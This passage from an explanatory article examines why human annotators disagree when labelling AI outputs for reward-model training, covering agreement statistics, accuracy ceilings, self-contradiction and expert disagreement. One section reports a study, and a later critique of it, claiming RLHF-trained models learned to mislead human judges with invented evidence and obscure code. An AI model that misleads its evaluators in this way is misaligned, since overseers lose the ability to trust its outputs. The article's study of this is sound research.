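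If three annotators answered at random on this scale, their labels would all fall within two points of each other on 28% of pairs, and the weighted kappa on those pairs would be about 0.8. With five random labels, the filter would never drop a pair, because at least three of the five must favour the same answer, and three labels on the same side are never more than two points apart. NVIDIA's annotators were surely much better than random, but a kappa of 0.89 can't show how much better. Wang and colleagues credit their recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, dropping the 13% of pairs with the widest disagreement raised weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72.

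Some projects report correlation with a group rather than agreement between individuals. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each expert's ranking from pairwise choices correlated with the consensus ranking at 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings. Averaging removes noise from the consensus, so these figures will be higher than the correlation between two single experts. Neither kind of correlation can be compared with a kappa.

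### Two explanations for the same 73%

Suppose each annotator independently has an 84% chance of picking the better output in every pair. Two annotators agree when both pick the better output or both pick the worse one, which happens about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73).

Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so clear that everyone picks the same output, and the other 54% are so close that everyone picks at random. Two annotators would then agree on all of the clear pairs and about half of the close ones, so their agreement rate would also be 46% + 27% = 73%.

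If annotators tend to pick the better output on every pair, extra labels make the data more accurate, and the majority of five people would be right 97% of the time. If annotators choose at random on 54% of pairs, the majority of five would also be random on those pairs, and a developer would do better to spend the money on new pairs.

One agreement rate can't distinguish these cases, but the way the labels split can, if there are enough labels on each pair:

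| Labels per pair | Split | 84% pick the better output on every pair | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 1–1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 3–0 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 2–1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 4–0 | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 3–1 | 39% | 27% |
| 4 | 2–2 | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 5–0 | 42% | 49% |
| 5 | 4–1 | 40% | 17% |
| 5 | 3–2 | 18% | 34% |

Collecting three labels per pair instead of two does not help explain why annotators disagree. When there are only two options, the share of pairs on which all three annotators agree always equals 1 − 1.5 × (1 − agreement rate), whatever causes the disagreement. For the research reports, an agreement rate of 71.4% implies that all three agreed on 57% of pairs. The paper reports 57.8%, which provides almost no information beyond the agreement rate.

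Four labels per pair are the minimum, and five work much better. With five labels on each of 100 pairs, the share of 4–1 splits has a standard error of at most five points, and the two cases differ by 23 points. With four labels per pair, the standard error is about the same, but the largest gap between the cases is only 12 points. Real data will fall between the two cases, so a project should plan for several hundred pairs with five labels each. The necklace specification would supply 1,000 such pairs in a project with 10,000.

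In Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, agreement with researchers rose from 72% for a single label to 77% for the majority of three. If annotators favored one summary equally strongly in every pair and researchers judged like annotators, the majority should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. If the disagreement came only from pairs on which annotators guessed at random, agreement should stay at 72%. The observed figure is close to the first prediction, which suggests that annotators tended to favor the same summary on most pairs instead of guessing on half of them. This evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from only the part of the data with enough shared comparisons.

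Even five labels can't show whether the 16% who chose the worse output made a mistake or have different preferences, because that requires asking the same people again.

### How accurate a reward model can be

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels by checking how often it gives the higher score to the output the annotator chose. Even a perfect model would miss some of these labels, because annotators disagree and its input doesn't identify the annotator. It would be right most often by predicting the more popular choice on every pair.

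The highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting annotators' choices is at least the rate at which two annotators agree, and it can be higher. The agreement rate is nonetheless often treated as the maximum, and *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for models trained on its labels. In the example where 84% of annotators pick the better output on every pair, a model that always predicts the better output is right 84% of the time, although two annotators agree only 73% of the time. The model does better because one annotator's choice is a noisy prediction of another's, while the model's prediction need not be noisy. If annotators instead all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, a 73% agreement rate does mean that no model can exceed 73% accuracy.

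Every other mixture falls between these two. For an agreement rate a on two-way choices, the ceiling lies between a and

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The research-report experts' agreement rate of 71.4% therefore puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 71% and 83%. The paper's own model reached 65.68% on held-out pairs, and the paper attributes most of the model's remaining errors to ambiguous pairs. That may be right, but the model could be anywhere from 6 to 17 points below the ceiling. If the test labels are majority votes of the three experts, the ceiling could be as high as 92%, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's label.

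| Reward model | Accuracy | Annotators' agreement | Possible range of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI news summaries | 66.5% | 66.9% | 67% to 79% |
| InstructGPT, familiar annotators | 72.4% | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
| Research reports | 65.7% | 71.4% | 71% to 83% |

In the first two rows, OpenAI's reward models matched a single annotator's ability to predict another's choice, but they may still have had room to improve by more than ten points. For the summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 points and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8, with no sign yet of a limit.

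A reward model can also be more accurate than the people it learned from when the test has its own standard of correctness. On a set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's reward model chose correctly 86% of the time, while the average person scored 75%. The model was trained on tens of thousands of choices, so individual annotators' errors largely cancelled out, though errors that most annotators make do not.

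### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Annotators can agree 73% of the time whether most of them prefer the better output or the worse one. If 84% of annotators prefer the worse output, two annotators still agree 73% of the time, and the majority of five picks the worse output on 97% of pairs. Collecting more labels would then make the wrong label look more certain.

Confident writing can produce this kind of shared error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated each answer's quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answer was. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, especially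 in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

Annotators can agree about factual errors and still be wrong. On an earlier set of answers, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement about factual errors with Gwet's AC1, a statistic related to kappa that is more reliable when one label is rare. It was 0.64, which they considered good. In their attention checks, crowdworkers rated more than 97% of deliberately mismatched answers below the alternative. But the crowdworkers also marked those answers as less factual, though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression and then find errors to fit it.

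Assertiveness had a 0.68 correlation with the quality ratings. Some of that may be because better answers sound more assertive, so the figure doesn't measure the bias. When Hosking and colleagues fitted the overall ratings to the marked errors, refusals lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. A label that records only which answer is better can therefore hide a factual mistake that both annotators would have minded if they had noticed it.

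The reward model in Stiennon and colleagues' study seems to have exaggerated a weak human preference for length. The researchers asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then asked other people to choose between the original and the edited version. People preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter. The model's preference fell much further, from 82.8% to 62.6%. The shortening edits may have been smaller improvements, but that can't explain why the model's preference fell so much more than people's did.

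Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Its reward model made three confident mistakes on the helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness test, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the reward model scored an answer that put the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538) far above an answer admitting ignorance. The researchers had written both answers, and the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so this was an unusually hard test.

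When the right answer is known, researchers can compare how well people's judgements match each other with how well they match the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave computer science and engineering students ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The students could write and run tests, and in a pilot they wrote about two simple ones per program. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the program's result on the full set of tests. The verdicts correlated more strongly, at 0.59, with whether the program passed the two simplest tests. The students agreed with each other partly because they relied on the same kind of simple test.

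Wen and colleagues also tested whether RLHF makes this worse. In a second task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made people more likely to accept their mistakes:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
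|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. People did not put in less effort, and those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

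There is now good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF caused these changes. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but dispute whether Wen and colleagues showed it happening.

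The criticism of the RLHF training doesn't affect the results on how people judged the models before that training. People judging those models' answers to questions about long texts were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The students judging programs were wrong 31% of the time. Preference annotators who compare long answers under time pressure may do no better at spotting errors, although seeing two contradictory answers could alert them to a mistake.

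To find a bias that annotators share, a project needs some pairs whose right answer is known independently of the annotators' majority vote. It could mix in pairs whose facts an expert has checked without a time limit, and make the wrong answer the longer or more confident one in half of them. If annotators choose the wrong answer much more often in that half, length or confidence is swaying them, even if they agree closely with one another.

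## When one annotator contradicts their own earlier judgement

Annotator 2 chose the short necklace answer but might choose the long one next month. The more often people change their own answers, the less consistently two people can agree, so a project should measure how often this happens before looking for differences between people.

If each person has some probability of choosing A on a given pair and answers afresh each time, then on average one person agrees with themselves at least as often as two different people agree with each other. The difference is twice the variance of that probability across people. The hundred annotators who judged the necklace answers split 69 to 31. If everyone had the same 69% chance of choosing the long answer, each person would repeat their own answer only 57% of the time, the same rate at which two people agree. If everyone instead had a firm preference,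 they would all repeat their answers every time.

Most groups will fall between these extremes. If annotators repeated their own choices on 68% of pairs and matched another annotator's on 63%, a group with identical tastes would still disagree on 32% of pairs. Differences between annotators would then account for only 5 of the 37 percentage points of disagreement.

### Why people change their answers

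Several examples in this section come from two datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues searched for people who had scored the same thing twice. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with language models and rated the answers on a slider, which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

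Some contradictions are mistakes. One PRISM participant scored an answer 47 one time and 1 another time, though it only repeated the question word for word. The participant probably hadn't read the answer when they gave it 47. Tired people make more mistakes, so contradictions that cluster late in a session suggest fatigue.

Other annotators read just enough to give an acceptable answer, which survey researchers call satisficing. They might pick the 356-word necklace answer because it looks thorough. This produces contradictions only if the shortcut varies, because someone who always picks the longer answer never contradicts themselves.

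Position on the page can also decide a choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and explained their choice by differences that did not exist. The effect on judgements of AI models seems much smaller. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 returning PRISM participants ranked four models shown in random positions. The rightmost model came top in 28.6% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A bias of that size matters mainly for close pairs, where swapping the sides could change the annotator's answer.

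The wording of a prompt has a similar effect. Two PluriHarms prompts asked, in different technical terms, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and the same person rated one 100 for harm and the other 0. The wording of the instructions matters too. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten freelancers worked from paraphrased versions of the same instructions. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.80, but it varied by about 0.07 with the wording.

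Sometimes annotators contradict themselves because they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to answer without having a view, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. One PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. An annotator choosing between two such greetings may have nothing to base the choice on.

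Finally, people may form an opinion while answering, from whatever comes to mind, which is called a constructed preference. In a classic case, people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A PRISM participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader was thinking about. Annotator 2 might prefer the short necklace answer when imagining a hurried shopper and the long one when imagining a present for their mother. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, the annotator would have a real reason for each choice.

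### How often it happened in the two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to match items of similar meaning that the same person had scored. They counted a score difference of 15 points or more as a contradiction, and found contradictions in 136 of 683 matches in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither figure measures only self-contradiction. Of the 136 PRISM contradictions, 135 involved the same prompt but only 65 involved the same answer, so more than half may partly reflect real differences between answers. An appendix reports 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, but from 43,933 matches instead of 683. The paper's statement that a typical PRISM annotator contradicted themselves on more than half of similar items seems to be based on this much larger set of matches.

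PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts. Its 673 matches come from seven pairs of similar prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so people had good reason to score them differently. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29.2% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7% by more than 30.

To find out what caused the contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average.

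| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An accurate answer about burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A request for a short story, answered with advice on writing a cookbook | 100 and 50 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a slip or a misunderstood task | 4 (9%) | An answer that repeats the user's message | 91 and 50 |
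| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A model agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

The classification depends largely on the subject of the conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues classified as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, seven of the eight factual cases, and none of the other 18. They asked of each case whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from two scores what a person was thinking. Greetings were also bound to be common in this sample, because a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. The 57% of cases classified as non-attitudes is therefore poor evidence of how often annotators have no opinion. The researchers also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

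Some of the 44 may be judgements made at the same time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model, and two replies to a thank-you could easily be identical. A person who gave them different scores on the same screen may have been trying to distinguish them.

### The flipped harm verdicts

The 18.6% of harm verdicts that flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators also came from PluriHarms. For this dataset, they measured consistency by theme rather than by repeating items. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones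 would look less consistent than someone who scores them all alike.

The 18.6% also appears to be too high. In the simulation described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% matches the sum of the two counts, 28 of 150, but only the 17 flips came from removing the less consistent annotators. Dropping a random half would also flip some close verdicts.

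The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, so a project's choice of whom to keep can change how strict its labels are. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict consistency from people's demographics, politics or psychological traits, so screening on those traits would not help.

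### Judging the same pair twice

Both datasets contain scores, and an annotator's scores can change without changing which answer they prefer. Someone who scores two answers 80 and 70 on a generous day and 50 and 40 on a harsh one prefers the same answer both times. A shift of a few points in one score can also reverse the order of two close answers. The contradictions in PRISM therefore can't be converted into a rate at which annotators contradict their own pairwise labels.

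The most direct evidence comes from a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

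| First judgement | Same answer preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about ten points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. A change from a preference to "about the same" also counts as a failure to repeat, so the rate of outright reversals may be lower than 32%. Still, the result is worse than one might expect, because the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences and participants were judging answers to their own questions. If all the changes were reversals and people's preferences were equally strong on every pair, 68% would mean that a person chose their usual favourite about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The researchers responded by using only the "much better" judgements,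 291 of 821, to build and test their reward model.

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had each participant rank four conversations and also rate them from 0 to 100. The top-ranked conversation also got the highest rating 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Participants answered two different questions in one sitting, so the mismatches reflect both unstable judgement and the change of format.

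People can be much more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference because it doesn't require weighing one quality against another.

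Choice-blindness experiments test whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. In the original version, experimenters asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly switched some of the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and often explained in detail why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Wu tried this with 50 online participants, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's dataset. On four of the 20 trials, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked for a reason. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

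One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's link with the morning star came from the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer in its place, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the substituted answer. Another 34.5% drew on the answer the participant had actually chosen, so these people seemed to remember their reasons even though they did not report the swap. Most of the rest were too vague to trace to either answer.

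The experiment shows that a written reason can be a poor guide to why someone chose an answer. It doesn't show that people would choose differently if they saw the pair again, because the page with the swap showed only one answer and nobody repeated a choice. Wu leaves test–retest stability to future work.

### Whether random choice already covers this

The usual defence of current practice is that reward models already allow for inconsistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator who chooses A three times out of four has a modest preference for A. Changes in either direction should average out over thousands of labels. Developers can also add terms for unreliable annotators or difficult items.

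Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences, because the variation reflects considerations the person cares about. They object that the model treats two other cases the same way. In one, the annotator has a non-attitude, so there is no preference to estimate. In the other, the judgement changes with the wording or the position of the answers, which a reward model should not learn. They argue that extra noise terms would not be enough, because each case needs a different remedy, such as discarding the label or rewriting the question.

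The point about non-attitudes is weaker for pairwise labels than it looks. If annotators choose at random between two equally good greetings, the reward model learns that the greetings are about equal, which is correct. Random labels do more damage when one answer is better. If 30% of labels on a pair are coin flips and the rest follow a score gap of 2, the reward model will learn a gap of about 1.2. The better answer still scores higher, but the smaller gap means that training favours it less strongly.

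Their argument about systematic effects is stronger, and PluriHarms has an example of each kind. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3. Individual changes cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so collecting more ratings would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely. (Some people may not have understood that the second version was equally dangerous, which is a lack of knowledge and not a whim.)

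Inattention doesn't explain everything either. Ghafouri and colleagues say that contradictions persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items.

### How to check

The cheapest check is to repeat some pairs in a later session. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that this adds 5% to 10% to the cost. If the interval is short, people can remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent. Over a longer interval their views could change, though general views seem to change slowly. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that a description they had written two years earlier still reflected how they wanted an AI to behave.

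The specification for the necklace question repeats 5% of pairs, always with the sides swapped, so a changed answer could be due to the swap or to ordinary instability. Swapping the sides on only half of the repeats would be better. A project with 10,000 pairs and 14,000 labels would then have about 350 repeats of each kind, enough to detect a position effect that lowers self-agreement by about seven percentage points.

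| Check | What a change suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair, same sides | Slips, fatigue, no opinion, or an opinion formed on the spot | A fixed habit, such as always choosing the left answer |
| Same pair, sides swapped | A position effect, if answers change more often than with the same sides | A habit unrelated to position, such as choosing the longer answer |
| Same pair, question reworded | A wording effect, if answers change more often than with the same wording | Whether the annotator took both wordings to mean the same thing |
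| Two identical answers | Guessing or inattention, if the annotator prefers one strongly | Careless choices between answers that look different |

An annotator who always clicks on the left answer would agree with themselves 100% of the time when a pair is repeated with the sides unchanged, and 0% of the time when the sides are swapped. If the question is reworded for the repeat, the new wording should not add a criterion. "Which answer would you rather have received?" could become "Which answer would you prefer to get?", but "Which answer would you prefer to get and trust?" would also ask about trust.

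Repeating pairs with an obvious winner helps separate careless mistakes from other causes. If annotators change their answers on 3% of those pairs and 35% of ordinary ones, carelessness can't be the main problem. A "can't judge" option also lets people with no opinion say so, instead of recording a preference they don't have.

Repeats are less useful for judging individuals. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per person, but even with 20, about one in nine people whose true self-agreement is 70% would score 55% or lower, and another one in nine would score 85% or higher. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeated 20 of 1,800 scenarios and gave participants more weight if their two sets of answers matched. This reduces the influence of careless people, but it also gives more weight to anyone who follows a fixed shortcut.

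*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking whether a person's choices form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, instead of repeating items. But a person choosing at random would pass on three-quarters of trios, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers form a circle. A circle also doesn't have to mean carelessness, as Tversky's bets illustrate.

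Self-consistency checks can't detect a mistake that an annotator makes every time. An annotator who always believes confident false claims will be consistent, as will one who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed". A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, since the annotator may have noticed an error on the second reading.

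## Why different annotators choose different answers from the same pair

If annotators 1 and 2 each repeated their choice every time they saw the necklace answers, their disagreement would come from something about the question, the answers or the two people, not from guessing. Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to identify such causes by examining the individual labels in MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2.

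MultiPref's 189 annotators compared answers directly. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators scored each answer separately, so Zhang and colleagues subtracted the scores to find the preferred answer, treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the pairs that NVIDIA had dropped for high disagreement.

"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" counts preferences as diverging when annotators disagree about which answer is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref's pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, one annotator thought one answer was significantly better while another annotator thought the other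 was.

### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators disagreed, and identified ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then labeled the causes in 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Class | Cause | What the annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
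| Response style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of writing is more pleasing | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether the request is safe to answer | 16% | 0% |
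| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether helping beats declining | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts, broken output | Whether there is an error and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. The necklace pair, Zhang and colleagues' example of verbosity, could also count as a case of an underspecified prompt. The zeros for HelpSteer2 probably reflect its prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from an Anthropic dataset that people wrote to get harmful replies from a model, and such prompts produce refusals.

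The percentages are rough. Nearly all are multiples of two, which is consistent with a sample of 50 pairs. If so, 38% would be 19 pairs, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The three coders also agreed only moderately about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

A bigger problem is that the coders inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the annotators. They also coded only the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Two answers to one prompt often differ in length and layout, and if they differ just as much on pairs where everyone agreed, those differences may not have caused the disagreement. The true shares for errors may be higher than 14% and 24%, because the coders could count only the mistakes they noticed. The table is therefore better evidence of which reasons are plausible than of how often each one caused a disagreement.

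### How two careful people reach opposite choices

Some prompts have two sensible readings. One in HelpSteer2 is "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer says it is a robust and scalable PostgreSQL server. The other shows the command prompt that a real server would show and waits for a command. An annotator who takes the request as a game will like the second answer, while one who expects a description will find it useless. They disagree because they read the request differently, and neither has misjudged the answers.

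When the reading is clear, an answer can still be better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree that the long necklace answer deserves 5 out of 5 for completeness and 2 for brevity, and that the short one deserves 2 for completeness and 4 for brevity. If an annotator gives completeness a weight of w and brevity the rest, the totals are

long answer: 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w

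short answer: 2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 2w

An annotator prefers the long answer whenever w is above 0.4. With a weight of 0.5, annotator 1 scores the long answer 3.5 and the short one 3.0. With a weight of 0.3, annotator 2 scores them 2.9 and 3.4. The two annotators could fill in a rubric identically and still choose different answers. Even weights of 0.41 and 0.39 produce opposite labels, although both annotators would then consider the answers almost equal.

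People seem to differ more about some qualities than others. Before PRISM's participants chatted with any model, Kirk and colleagues asked them to rate the importance of different qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. The importance of a model reflecting their own values averaged only 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Most people want an answer to be accurate, so they are more likely to disagree about its other qualities.

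Annotators can disagree about what "helpful" means. If a student asks for the derivative of x² sin x, one answer might give only the result, 2x sin x + x² cos x, and another might explain the product rule and leave the last step to the student. An annotator who thinks help means saving effort will choose the result, while one who thinks it means preparing the student for the next problem will choose the explanation. Similarly, for a MultiPref prompt about Schrödinger's cat, one answer describes the thought experiment as a criticism of "the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics", and the other says it shows the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. Which is more helpful depends on whether the reader has heard of the Copenhagen interpretation.

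Some choices depend on the annotator's taste. MultiPref includes a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and the two answers open with different invented verse. More explicit instructions would not settle which is funnier. In HelpSteer2's example of a disagreement over format, both answers compare two Chinese styles of hot pot, but one is organised by feature (spiciness, broth, dipping sauces) and the other by city.

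Annotators can disagree because only some of them notice an error. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a group in number theory, and one answer gives the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is a method for listing prime numbers. An annotator who knows this will reject the answer, but one who doesn't may find it confident and well explained. This kind of disagreement has a right answer, but a majority vote can miss it if few annotators know the subject.

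Annotators' values matter most when a model might decline to answer. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other lists some. Annotators who think the question is about cruelty will choose differently from those who think it is about ordinary training, and they can't settle the disagreement by checking a fact. People can also disagree about how to decline. Another MultiPref prompt asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer says that all people have the capacity for both privilege and oppression, while the other apologises and rejects the premise. In PRISM, refusals lowered participants' scores on average, and stock phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them less. But these features, together with length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

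### When the annotators are experts

Hiring experts should reduce disagreements caused by missed errors, but experts may still hold different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing the rating scales. Each then scored the same 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

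The psychiatrists agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers commonly regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, where their scores deviated from their shared average by 0.60 points, than on those that risked punishing behaviour related to ADHD, where the deviation was 0.46.

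In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different idea of good care. Expert A asked of every response "could this hurt someone?" and was generous to any that passed. Expert B worried about a safe response "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". Expert C put cultural context first, because advice that suits one community can be wrong for another.

The experts disagreed most sharply about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response conveys the limits of what an AI can do. Expert C gave a high mark only if the response reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Hardly any did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A's average score for boundaries was 3.8 and C's was 2.1.

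Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging experts' scores produces a standard that none of the experts holds. That is a fair objection for ratings, but the same disagreement would affect pairwise labels differently. Two responses picked at random would both have received a 2 from C about 85% of the time. C would then have no preference between them on this factor, so Expert A's preference would decide the label. The comparison would hide the disagreement without resolving it, because the label cannot show that C considers both answers inadequate.

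Two other results in the paper are weaker than they look. When A gave a response 4 for boundaries, C gave it 2 in 96% of cases, but C gave 2 to 92% of all responses, so the 96% is weak evidence that the two scores are related. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every factor in one place, but describes higher harm scores as meaning more harm in another. If 5 was the best score, C, supposedly the strictest of the three, found the responses less harmful than the other two did.

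Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and their disagreement reflected their philosophies rather than confusion about the task. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But their dispute over boundaries was about a simple rule, that the response must say it comes from an AI and not a professional. A project that adopted the rule, or explicitly rejected it, would probably get consistent labels, even if A and C still held different views about care. It would be harder to write such a rule for empathy. Jafari and colleagues also suggest asking experts to declare their approach before they start, so that each label comes with the philosophy behind it and the project doesn't have to choose one. Their study can't show how stable those philosophies are, because it had only three experts and each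 rated every response once.

### How much a person's background explains

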